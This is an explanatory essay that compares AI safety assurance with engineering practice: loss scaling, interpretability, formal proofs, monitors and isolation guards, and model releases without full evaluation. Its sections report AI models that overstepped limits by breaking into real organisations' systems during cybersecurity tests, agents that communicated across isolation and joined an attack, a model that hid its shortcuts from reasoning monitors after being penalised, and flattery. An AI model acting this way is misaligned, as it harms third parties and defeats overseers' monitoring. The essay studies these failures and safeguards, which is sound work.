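Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them without saying so. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair measure of how many it took, it took 126 in the same amount of work at the end, about 46 of them without saying so. The number it didn't mention had roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention had fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

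Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other researchers had seen the same effect in earlier experiments. Designers of mechanical switches do not usually have to worry that an attempt to correct a fault will only make it harder to detect.

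The people who train these models can also be wrong about which stage of training matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to a pretrained Gemini model to see which of the finished model's safety-related properties would appear. Most did, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to those properties. The team had expected otherwise, and it cautions that the finding may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

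Some properties of a model go unnoticed until somebody invents a way to measure them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters because developers rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist.

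### What developers can predict

Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it, and do so remarkably well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, it is approximately:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

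The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Doubling the number of weights reduces the second term by about a fifth, however large the model already is. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This relationship is an engineering law and the best reason to think that a model's design is informative.

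Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the law is useful in practice. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was responding to Pachocki, who on 22 November 2026 had published OpenAI's record of loss and proposed that companies use loss to agree on common limits. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models were not trained on.

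The loss can be converted back into a probability, a kind of average of the chances that the model gave to the correct next token:

| Model, with figures from Pachocki | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

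On this scale, only seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that can make important discoveries in mathematics. Someone who knew in 2023 that the loss would reach 0.76 would still not have known what such a model could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's own forecast gives the range but not the capabilities.

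The loss gives even less information about rare behaviour, because it is an average. Suppose that one token in a million determines whether a model does something dangerous, and that a change in training lowers the probability of the safe token from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. The loss on that token rises by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the average rises by about 0.0000022. Before 2026, OpenAI's average was falling by 0.022 a year, 10,000 times as much, so the model would have become dangerous without any visible effect on the loss curve.

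Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already admitted in the GPT-4 report that some abilities were hard to predict. On one task, larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

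### When the trend changed pace

In 2026 the loss itself began to fall faster than its earlier trend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's record two days after it appeared. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

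This does not refute Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which relates loss to the size of the model and its training data, not to the date. Raschka would have liked OpenAI's figures plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help show whether the models had departed from a scaling law or OpenAI had simply started training much bigger ones. In either case, a forecast made by extending the old curve to the end of 2026 would have been badly wrong.

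gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together, which would make the jump a one-off. Another possible explanation is that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz attributes this worry to the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI itself says its sample of unseen code is small. He also points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training.

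Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text. One of the broader measures, an index from the research group Epoch AI, had changed pace earlier. It rose by about 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and by about 6 for other models.

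Some researchers want to predict behaviour more directly, from what happens during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a tendency to deceive, more or less common. The paper, which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject. If the method works well, developers could find out why a bad trait is spreading and change the training that causes it. They would still have to think of the trait, find a way to measure it, and take the measurements from training runs, so the method would improve testing rather than replace it.

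### Reading the weights

If the behaviour lies in the weights, perhaps people can learn to read it there, which researchers call interpretability. Full success would fix the weakest point in the argument from simplicity, because engineers could identify a model's working parts and predict what they would do together.

The most detailed early attempt was *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to answer particular questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model actually used the Texas pattern to reach its answer. They also found that the model did addition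 by a different method from the one it described when asked.

The researchers acknowledge that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation covers a single prompt and relies on a simplified substitute for the model that leaves out some of the computation. Such partial explanations are not enough on their own to justify releasing a model.

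Interpretability has also helped people find a planted fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal using methods that included interpretability. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find it. Access to the inside of a model clearly helps, but searching the training data also helped the successful teams. Finding one hidden goal also does not show how many others a team would miss.

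*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of several open models that tracks how far the model is acting as a helpful assistant rather than some other character. When a conversation pushed a model away from the assistant role, it became more likely to behave harmfully, and keeping its activity within a normal range made harmful behaviour less common. This is useful for monitoring, and it fits Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment. But a single direction only summarises a model's behaviour and cannot specify everything the model will do.

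A more radical approach is to build models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights in small models to be zero, so that each component had few connections. This let them isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program, and check that the rest of the model was unnecessary for the task. This is closer to the engineers' sense of simplicity than anything else described here. However, such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the tasks were very easy.

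Like evaluations, these methods are much better at showing that something is present in a model than that it is absent. The argument from simplicity depends on showing absence, and to do that researchers would need an account of nearly everything the weights can do.

### Formal proof

Mathematical proof can establish that something will never happen, and with AI it takes much less work to produce for ordinary software. In a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic's account of the project, contrasts this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded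 test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

For properties like that, a proof is better than any number of tests because it covers every input its assumptions allow. The Ariane 5 engineers could have used one to establish whether a value would ever exceed its permitted range, if they had based it on the right flight path. But the proofs are about code that somebody wrote, in which each instruction has a defined meaning and engineers can state exactly what counts as a memory error. The proofs Claude wrote are about the libraries, not about Claude itself. A proof that the software running a language model will never crash would not rule out harmful answers from the model.

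Proofs about learned weights are possible when the network is small and the requirement is exact. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had roughly 13,000 weights and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They could therefore state a requirement in numbers, for example how a network should respond to a distant and much slower aircraft, and check it for every input in a range. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows how to define a harmful answer in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

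Better interpretability might make larger proofs feasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried combining the two on tiny language-model-style networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The more they understood about how a network worked, the shorter they could make a proof of its minimum accuracy. But their explanations always left out small irregularities in the weights, and they had to assume the worst about anything left out. These worst-case assumptions added up from step to step and weakened the guarantee, even in networks that only compared numbers.

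## Reliable is not the same as safe: simple safeguards

A sound argument from simplicity shows that a system will do its job, but not that it will do nothing else that is harmful. A garage door that opens whenever its owner presses the button is reliable, but it may also open at night when a neighbour presses a similar button. The owner could test their own button a thousand times without discovering this.

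Engineers distinguish failures of omission, in which a system doesn't act when it should, from failures of commission, in which it acts when it shouldn't. A reactor's protection system fails by omission if it misses an emergency and by commission if it shuts down a healthy reactor. Littlewood and Rushby note that a failure of commission can be a serious danger in one system and only an annoying false alarm in another.

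Designers often make one kind of failure less likely by making the other more likely. The two channels at Sizewell B make a missed emergency less likely, but either can cause a needless shutdown. If each channel caused one every ten years, the station would have about one every five years. If designers instead required both channels to agree, needless shutdowns would be rare, but the reactor would be in danger whenever either channel missed an emergency.

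### A bomb that might explode too soon

Little Boy could fail by not exploding, a failure of omission, or by exploding anywhere but over the target, a failure of commission. Its makers' famous confidence was about the first kind. On 9 July 1945, a week before the Trinity test, the Los Alamos physicist Norman Ramsey wrote to Oppenheimer about the second. *Dangers from Accidental Detonations* (Ramsey, 1945) reported that the laboratory's Weapons Committee had done all it could to prevent an accidental explosion, given the tight schedule and the newness of the device. The chance was small but still not zero, and a large nuclear explosion could "neutralize a considerable fraction of an important Army advance base". The committee wanted Groves to know this before he decided to use the bomb in its present form.

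The committee agreed unanimously that one of the more serious dangers was a crash on take-off, because a fire might set the bomb off. Francis Birch, a geophysicist who worked on the bomb, had proposed that the crew finish loading it in flight, and the committee accepted. Birch assured the members that the operation could be simple enough for the gain in safety to outweigh a small loss in reliability. The committee recommended the change four weeks before the flight, although people long credited the idea to Deak Parsons, the ordnance expert who armed the bomb aboard the aircraft.

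The work that convinced the makers that Little Boy would explode gave them no reason to think it would survive a crash without exploding. If anything, it gave them reason to expect the opposite, because a weapon that almost always explodes once its mechanism operates will also almost always explode if an accident operates the mechanism.

The two claims also differ in how much they cover. The makers needed the bomb to explode at one moment, near a chosen height over a chosen city, and at no other time, whether in storage, on the runway or in the air. A single successful explosion would have been good evidence that the bomb was reliable, but practically none that it was safe.

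Ramsey gave no figures, but the arithmetic for deciding whether to run a test also applies here. Suppose loading in flight raised the chance of a dud by one in 1,000 and removed a one-in-10,000 chance of a nuclear explosion at the base. The change was then worth making if the planners thought losing much of the base would be more than ten times as bad as a dud. They very likely did, since thousands of their own people lived there.

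The committee arranged for the aircraft to take off without a fully loaded bomb, so it did not have to work out how one would behave in a fire on board. This dealt with only one of the dangers.

### What else a capable model will do

Most tests of an AI model's ability look for failures of omission. Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a disk. The agent might fail by omission and leave the disk full, or by commission and delete files that somebody needs. An agent that deleted the wrong files would still get full marks on a benchmark that measures only free space.

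A higher score can be a reason for more concern. A model that cannot find its way around a computer network cannot break into one, whatever its tendencies. As models improve, they become able to do more things they shouldn't, and evidence of the improvement is little help in predicting whether they will do them.

As with the bomb, a claim that a model won't cause harm has to cover far more situations than a claim that it works. A developer can show that a model can write a working program by having it write one. To show that the model will never sabotage a program, the developer would need to know what it does with every request in every setting, which neither testing the model nor examining its weights can yet establish.

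### Putting a guard around the model

Perhaps developers could block a model's harmful actions with a simple component placed around it. They would not need to predict what the model would do, much as the Weapons Committee dealt with the crash without predicting what the bomb would do. People would have to check only the simple component.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the most careful case for simple safeguards. One of its examples is a geofence, a boundary that a vehicle must not cross. Learned software might steer a drone in ways nobody can foresee, but a guard needs only the drone's position and a map to stop it at the boundary. Engineers can write such a guard as ordinary software and check it thoroughly.

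Other guards need to perceive more. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, which engineers do not know how to do well without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate assuredly guarded systems, whose guards people can verify, from unassuredly guarded ones, whose guards themselves rely on AI. An unassured guard may still prevent many accidents, particularly if it works differently from the main system, but nobody can guarantee it in the same way because its behaviour also comes from training.

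In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". They regard aligning opaque models as intractable. They want regulators to require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses, and to look at the whole deployed system instead of the model alone.

### What a monitor allows an engineer to claim

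The mathematics behind this reply comes from Littlewood and Rushby, who extended their two-channel bound to monitored architectures. In these, an operational channel does all the work, and a monitor watches it and raises an alarm if it breaks a safety rule. Other systems then ignore the channel's output. This turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function. The monitor does not repair the channel, so something else, such as a second computer or a pilot, has to take over the work.

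Let F be the rate at which the operational channel breaks the rule, and P the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The reasoning for two channels again gives a product, F × P. The channel and the monitor may also share equipment, such as a sensor, so let M be the rate of unnoticed violations from shared equipment. Then:

rate of unnoticed violations ≤ M + F × P

Suppose the operational channel breaks the rule once in 1,000 hours and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor is imperfect. Leaving aside shared equipment, the bound is one unnoticed violation in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure by testing alone would take roughly three million failure-free hours. With the monitor, engineers need only about 3,000 such hours, plus good grounds for confidence in the monitor. The method is attractive for AI because engineers do not have to know why the operational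 channel fails.

Shared equipment can undo much of this. If a common sensor hides a violation once in 100,000 hours, the total rate rises to about 1.1 in 100,000 hours, eleven times the product alone. Littlewood and Rushby think careful design can make M small.

Aircraft designers already use the principle. Industry guidelines suggest that a system in the most critical class, Level A, can pair an operational channel built to the less demanding Level C with a monitor built to Level A. Engineers can generate some monitors automatically from a formally stated rule, with a proof that the monitor will raise an alarm as soon as the operational channel breaks the rule.

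### False alarms

A monitor introduces a new danger, because it can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Its rate of false alarms has a similar bound, with separate figures for shared equipment and for the monitor's own faults. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers need either a mild response to the alarm or very strong evidence about the monitor, for example that the chance it has a fault that could cause false alarms is only one in a million. That chance can be as high as about one in 1,000 if tests show that even a faulty monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

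On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while during the recovery attempt.

The monitor worked as designed, but the rule it checked was a poor indicator of the fault its designers wanted to detect. Littlewood and Rushby write that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". A claim of possible perfection covers whether the monitor applies its rule, not whether the rule matches the danger. That match varies by situation, so engineers have to treat it as a matter of reliability.

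Littlewood and Rushby suspect that worry about false alarms also explains why the low-fuel warning was suppressed in the A340 emergency of 2005, since the main fuel computers had more sensors and could judge fuel levels better. If so, a measure against failures of commission (false alarms) caused a failure of omission (a missing warning). They think a better monitor would have watched how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier, probably without many false alarms. They recommend taking such rules from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe enough for its use, rather than from each computer's requirements.

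False alarms also lead people to ignore true ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that search for flaws in the company's training tasks, such as rewards for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Guards for general-purpose models

The bound depends on Littlewood and Rushby's assumption that a fault in the monitor gives no information about how often the operational channel will break the rule. This is reasonable for a fuel computer, which does not search for gaps in its monitor, but less so for an AI agent, which might try many routes when working hard to finish a task and keep using one that works.

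Suppose an agent tries to do something forbidden once in 1,000 hours when the guard is sound, but once an hour after it has found a gap. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the guard has such a gap, the bound is one unnoticed violation in 1,000 hours. A developer who had measured the agent's behaviour only behind a sound guard would have estimated one in a million hours, which is a thousand times too low. The guard is still useful, but safety now depends entirely on its having no gap.

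Developers also have to find a rule that a simple guard can check. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for an assistant that writes programs, answers letters and makes travel bookings. A harmful letter may use nearly the same words as a harmless one. They expect that checking such work will usually need more AI, which makes the guard itself unassured. But ordinary software can check some things that only AI can produce. For example, a small proof checker can verify a long proof without information about how the model found it.

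They also point out that a system's capabilities can cause harm even when it doesn't malfunction. If a criminal asks a model to help plan an attack and it does, the model has been reliable from the criminal's point of view.

Isolation looks like the best candidate for a simple guard on a general-purpose model. Nothing inside the test environment may connect to the outside world. Enforcing this rule doesn't require interpreting what the model writes, and people can check that it holds by trying to connect out. Developers rely on isolation when they test models for dangerous skills.

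### Four tests that reached real systems

To test whether its models can attack computer systems, Anthropic has them try to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems. None of the three had contacted Anthropic, and the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

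In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

The instructions in all four exercises told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. The models could therefore reach the internet without bypassing any safeguard.

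Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had both assumed that the environment was sealed. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between them, and neither knew about the open connection until the search in July. Carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal it sooner. Managers on the Genesis project made a similar mistake when they assumed that a test of the switches covered something it did not. In both cases, the check was simple and therefore easy to take for granted.

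The isolation had a fault, so P was effectively one and the only protection left was a low F, which depended on the model's own restraint. F was unusually high in these tests because the models were told to attack something and were not told which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models, to measure what the models themselves could do. It acknowledges that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

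The false belief about isolation therefore did more damage than an ordinary fault in a safeguard. It made running without the other safeguards seem acceptable. It was also written into the instructions, where it encouraged the models to treat real organisations as part of the exercise. Littlewood and Rushby would count this as a shared cause, like the sensor that misleads both a computer and its monitor. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

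### Whether the models' own restraint would have helped

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

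Researchers tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had originally stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

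Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. They always stated first that the situation was simulated, which was true, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

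Anthropic also checked whether its learned monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that accompany Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters for dangerous actions by its autonomous coding agents would have blocked two. New monitors that act while a model is running also catch such behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents, when it already knew what to look for.

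Another new kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. This is another shared cause of failure, because a monitor that judges danger from the model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes. A device that only counts connections to the outside world would not have been affected by the model's reasoning.

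### How far isolation can be trusted

Anthropic now requires its staff and outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every cybersecurity evaluation. Testers should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. This tests the isolation as a complete system, and is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. Testers must also give the model explicit limits, phrased as instructions rather than claims about its surroundings, so that the limits still apply if those claims would have been wrong.

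These checks would probably have prevented all four incidents, but they give less assurance against unknown flaws. The rule that nothing may connect to the outside is simple, but the software that enforces it often is not. According to Anthropic, models from OpenAI had escaped through a previously unknown weakness. A developer who wants to call the isolation possibly perfect has to make that claim about the software that enforces the rule.

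Developers may also need properties other than isolation from the outside world, such as isolation between agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

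Some work cannot be done in isolation. An agent that answers email or books flights, for example, needs internet access. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. A safeguard for an agent with access has to distinguish good connections from bad ones, and developers mostly have to rely on learned monitors to do this.

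Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic thinks Claude should behave well even when other layers fail, while Bloomfield and Rushby would rather people stopped trying to align models and engineered the systems around them. The bound partly supports both views. When shared causes are negligible, the rate of unnoticed harm depends on F × P, so making the model ten times less likely to attempt something harmful reduces that rate as much as making a gap in the guard ten times less likely. For a sealed test environment, the guard is much easier to improve than the model, because people can check a connection in an afternoon. For an agent with internet access, there may be no simple guard to improve, and then most of the safety has to come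 from the model.

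## AI models released without a full evaluation, and the rules that allow it

An agent with internet access depends mostly on its model's own restraint, so it matters how well the developer evaluated that model before release. When critics complain that a company released a model without safety testing, they may mean any of four things:

- The developer did not evaluate the model.
- The developer evaluated the model but published the results late or not at all.
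- The developer evaluated a closely related model and assumed that the results would carry over.
- The developer changed a model it had already evaluated, and judged the change too small to need another evaluation.

These cases are not equally worrying, though they can look the same from outside because each involves people using a model that no system card describes. An unpublished evaluation may have protected users well, but nobody except the developer can check it. A developer who relies on a related model is making an argument, as the makers of Little Boy did, and others can examine its premises if the developer states them.

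### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model. Two weeks later, Google had still not published a system card for it (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a short model card in mid-April.

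If the spokesperson was right, Google had evaluated the model and was late in publishing the results. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, objected that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety later. Her objection would be fair if Google had tested late, but Google had admitted only to reporting late. Late reporting is still a problem, because outside experts cannot point out a missing test until they know which tests the developer ran. Critics also said the delay broke Google's 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports, including dangerous-capability evaluations, on all major new public models more powerful than the best then available.

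The spokesperson did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025). Yet Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* that the model scored higher on coding benchmarks than OpenAI's existing GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Whether a model is at the frontier depends on which abilities people compare, and with which other models.

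OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already evaluated. He also said it did as well as GPT-4o on the company's standard safety evaluations. According to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, he called the safety considerations substantial but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI also opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, and promised to publish evaluation results there more often.

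OpenAI ran its standard safety evaluations on GPT-4.1 but did not publish the results at first. For dangerous capabilities, it seems to have relied at least partly on a comparison with a stronger model. It is not publicly known which tests for those capabilities, if any, it ran on GPT-4.1 itself.

### The Pro models

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. A group of outside researchers looked for safety evaluations of Pro and found none. They thought Pro was probably the best system in the world for some tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research. They considered it highly unlikely that Pro posed such a risk, but objected to the precedent. They had noticed the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro after accidentally running it on a biology benchmark and getting surprisingly high scores.

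Readers soon pointed out that the practice was older than first thought. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred people to the system card for o3 because the two used the same underlying model. In its GPT-5 system card that August, OpenAI called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version. A Pro version has the same weights as the ordinary model but uses more computing power to make several attempts at a problem in parallel.

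OpenAI therefore seems to have relied on evaluations of a closely related model for GPT-5.4 Pro. It may also have tested Pro privately, but nobody outside the company can say whether it did. In discussing o3-pro, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had reasonably asked the company to say so if it skips a full assessment because it expects similar results.

OpenAI was more open about this with the next Pro model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company wrote that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro. It evaluates Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing power "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". It did so for several biology tests:

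| Biology test | Level OpenAI watches for | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% (expert baseline) | below 80% | 81.67% |
| Biochemistry, gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30 points | 1.35 points | 8.29 points |
| Recognising which protein binds to a target | 50% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 80% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

In three of the four tests, Pro scored well below the level that would worry OpenAI, so GPT-5.5 was a good enough proxy. In the fourth, which tested practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored above the expert baseline and GPT-5.5 did not. The margin was narrow, and OpenAI was already applying its stronger biological safeguards to its main reasoning models, so the result probably changed little. But if the company had been using this test to decide whether to introduce those safeguards, relying on GPT-5.5's score would have led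 to the wrong decision for Pro.

OpenAI did not run one set of hacking exercises on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already done about as well as the exercises could measure. That is a sensible reason to skip them, but we still don't know how much better Pro is at harder exercises. On another hacking benchmark, both models scored slightly higher than earlier ones.

OpenAI has continued to sell settings that use extra computing power. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, has one called ultra, which by default coordinates four agents in parallel and can do better on difficult tasks, according to Tabbit's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 release notes and benchmark results*. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI began to show how scores change as a model reasons for longer, instead of giving one score. This is an improvement because readers can see whether the score is still climbing at the highest setting,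 but a curve for one agent does not show how well four perform together. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra would have a Pro version too.

### Updates that seemed small

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several tests before release, although people often cite the update as untested. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the other results.

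None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so repeating them would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI thought that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the influence of the reward that had limited flattery. The company had tested the update but not announced it, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

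In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the software that gives instructions to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The model's weights stayed the same, but for about 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Outdated instructions had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so it echoed users with extremist views.

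xAI identified the harmful lines within days by experimenting with the instructions. A test before the change would therefore probably have exposed the problem, as long as it included replies to extremist posts. Whether xAI ran any test beforehand is not publicly known, so this could be a case of no evaluation or of an inadequate one.

Companies often make changes of this general type. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's standing instructions to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone, and announced the change in a short entry in its *Model Release Notes*. Nobody seems to have reported any harm from it. The entry describes the change by its intended effect, and xAI could have described its instructions to Grok the same way.

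Bigger updates can shift safety scores noticeably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models it updated in August, compares successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 85.2 per cent of replies were acceptable after the May update and 96.7 per cent after the June update. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that replaced it scored 90.1 per cent. OpenAI called this fall statistically significant, though it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users.

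These scores are comparable only because OpenAI tested the versions side by side. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave the original model 70.3 per cent for handling requests for gory content. In August, OpenAI gave the same model 60.4 per cent on a test with the same name. The company warns that its tests and scoring methods change over time, so a developer cannot show that an update is harmless by comparing its score with one from an old card.

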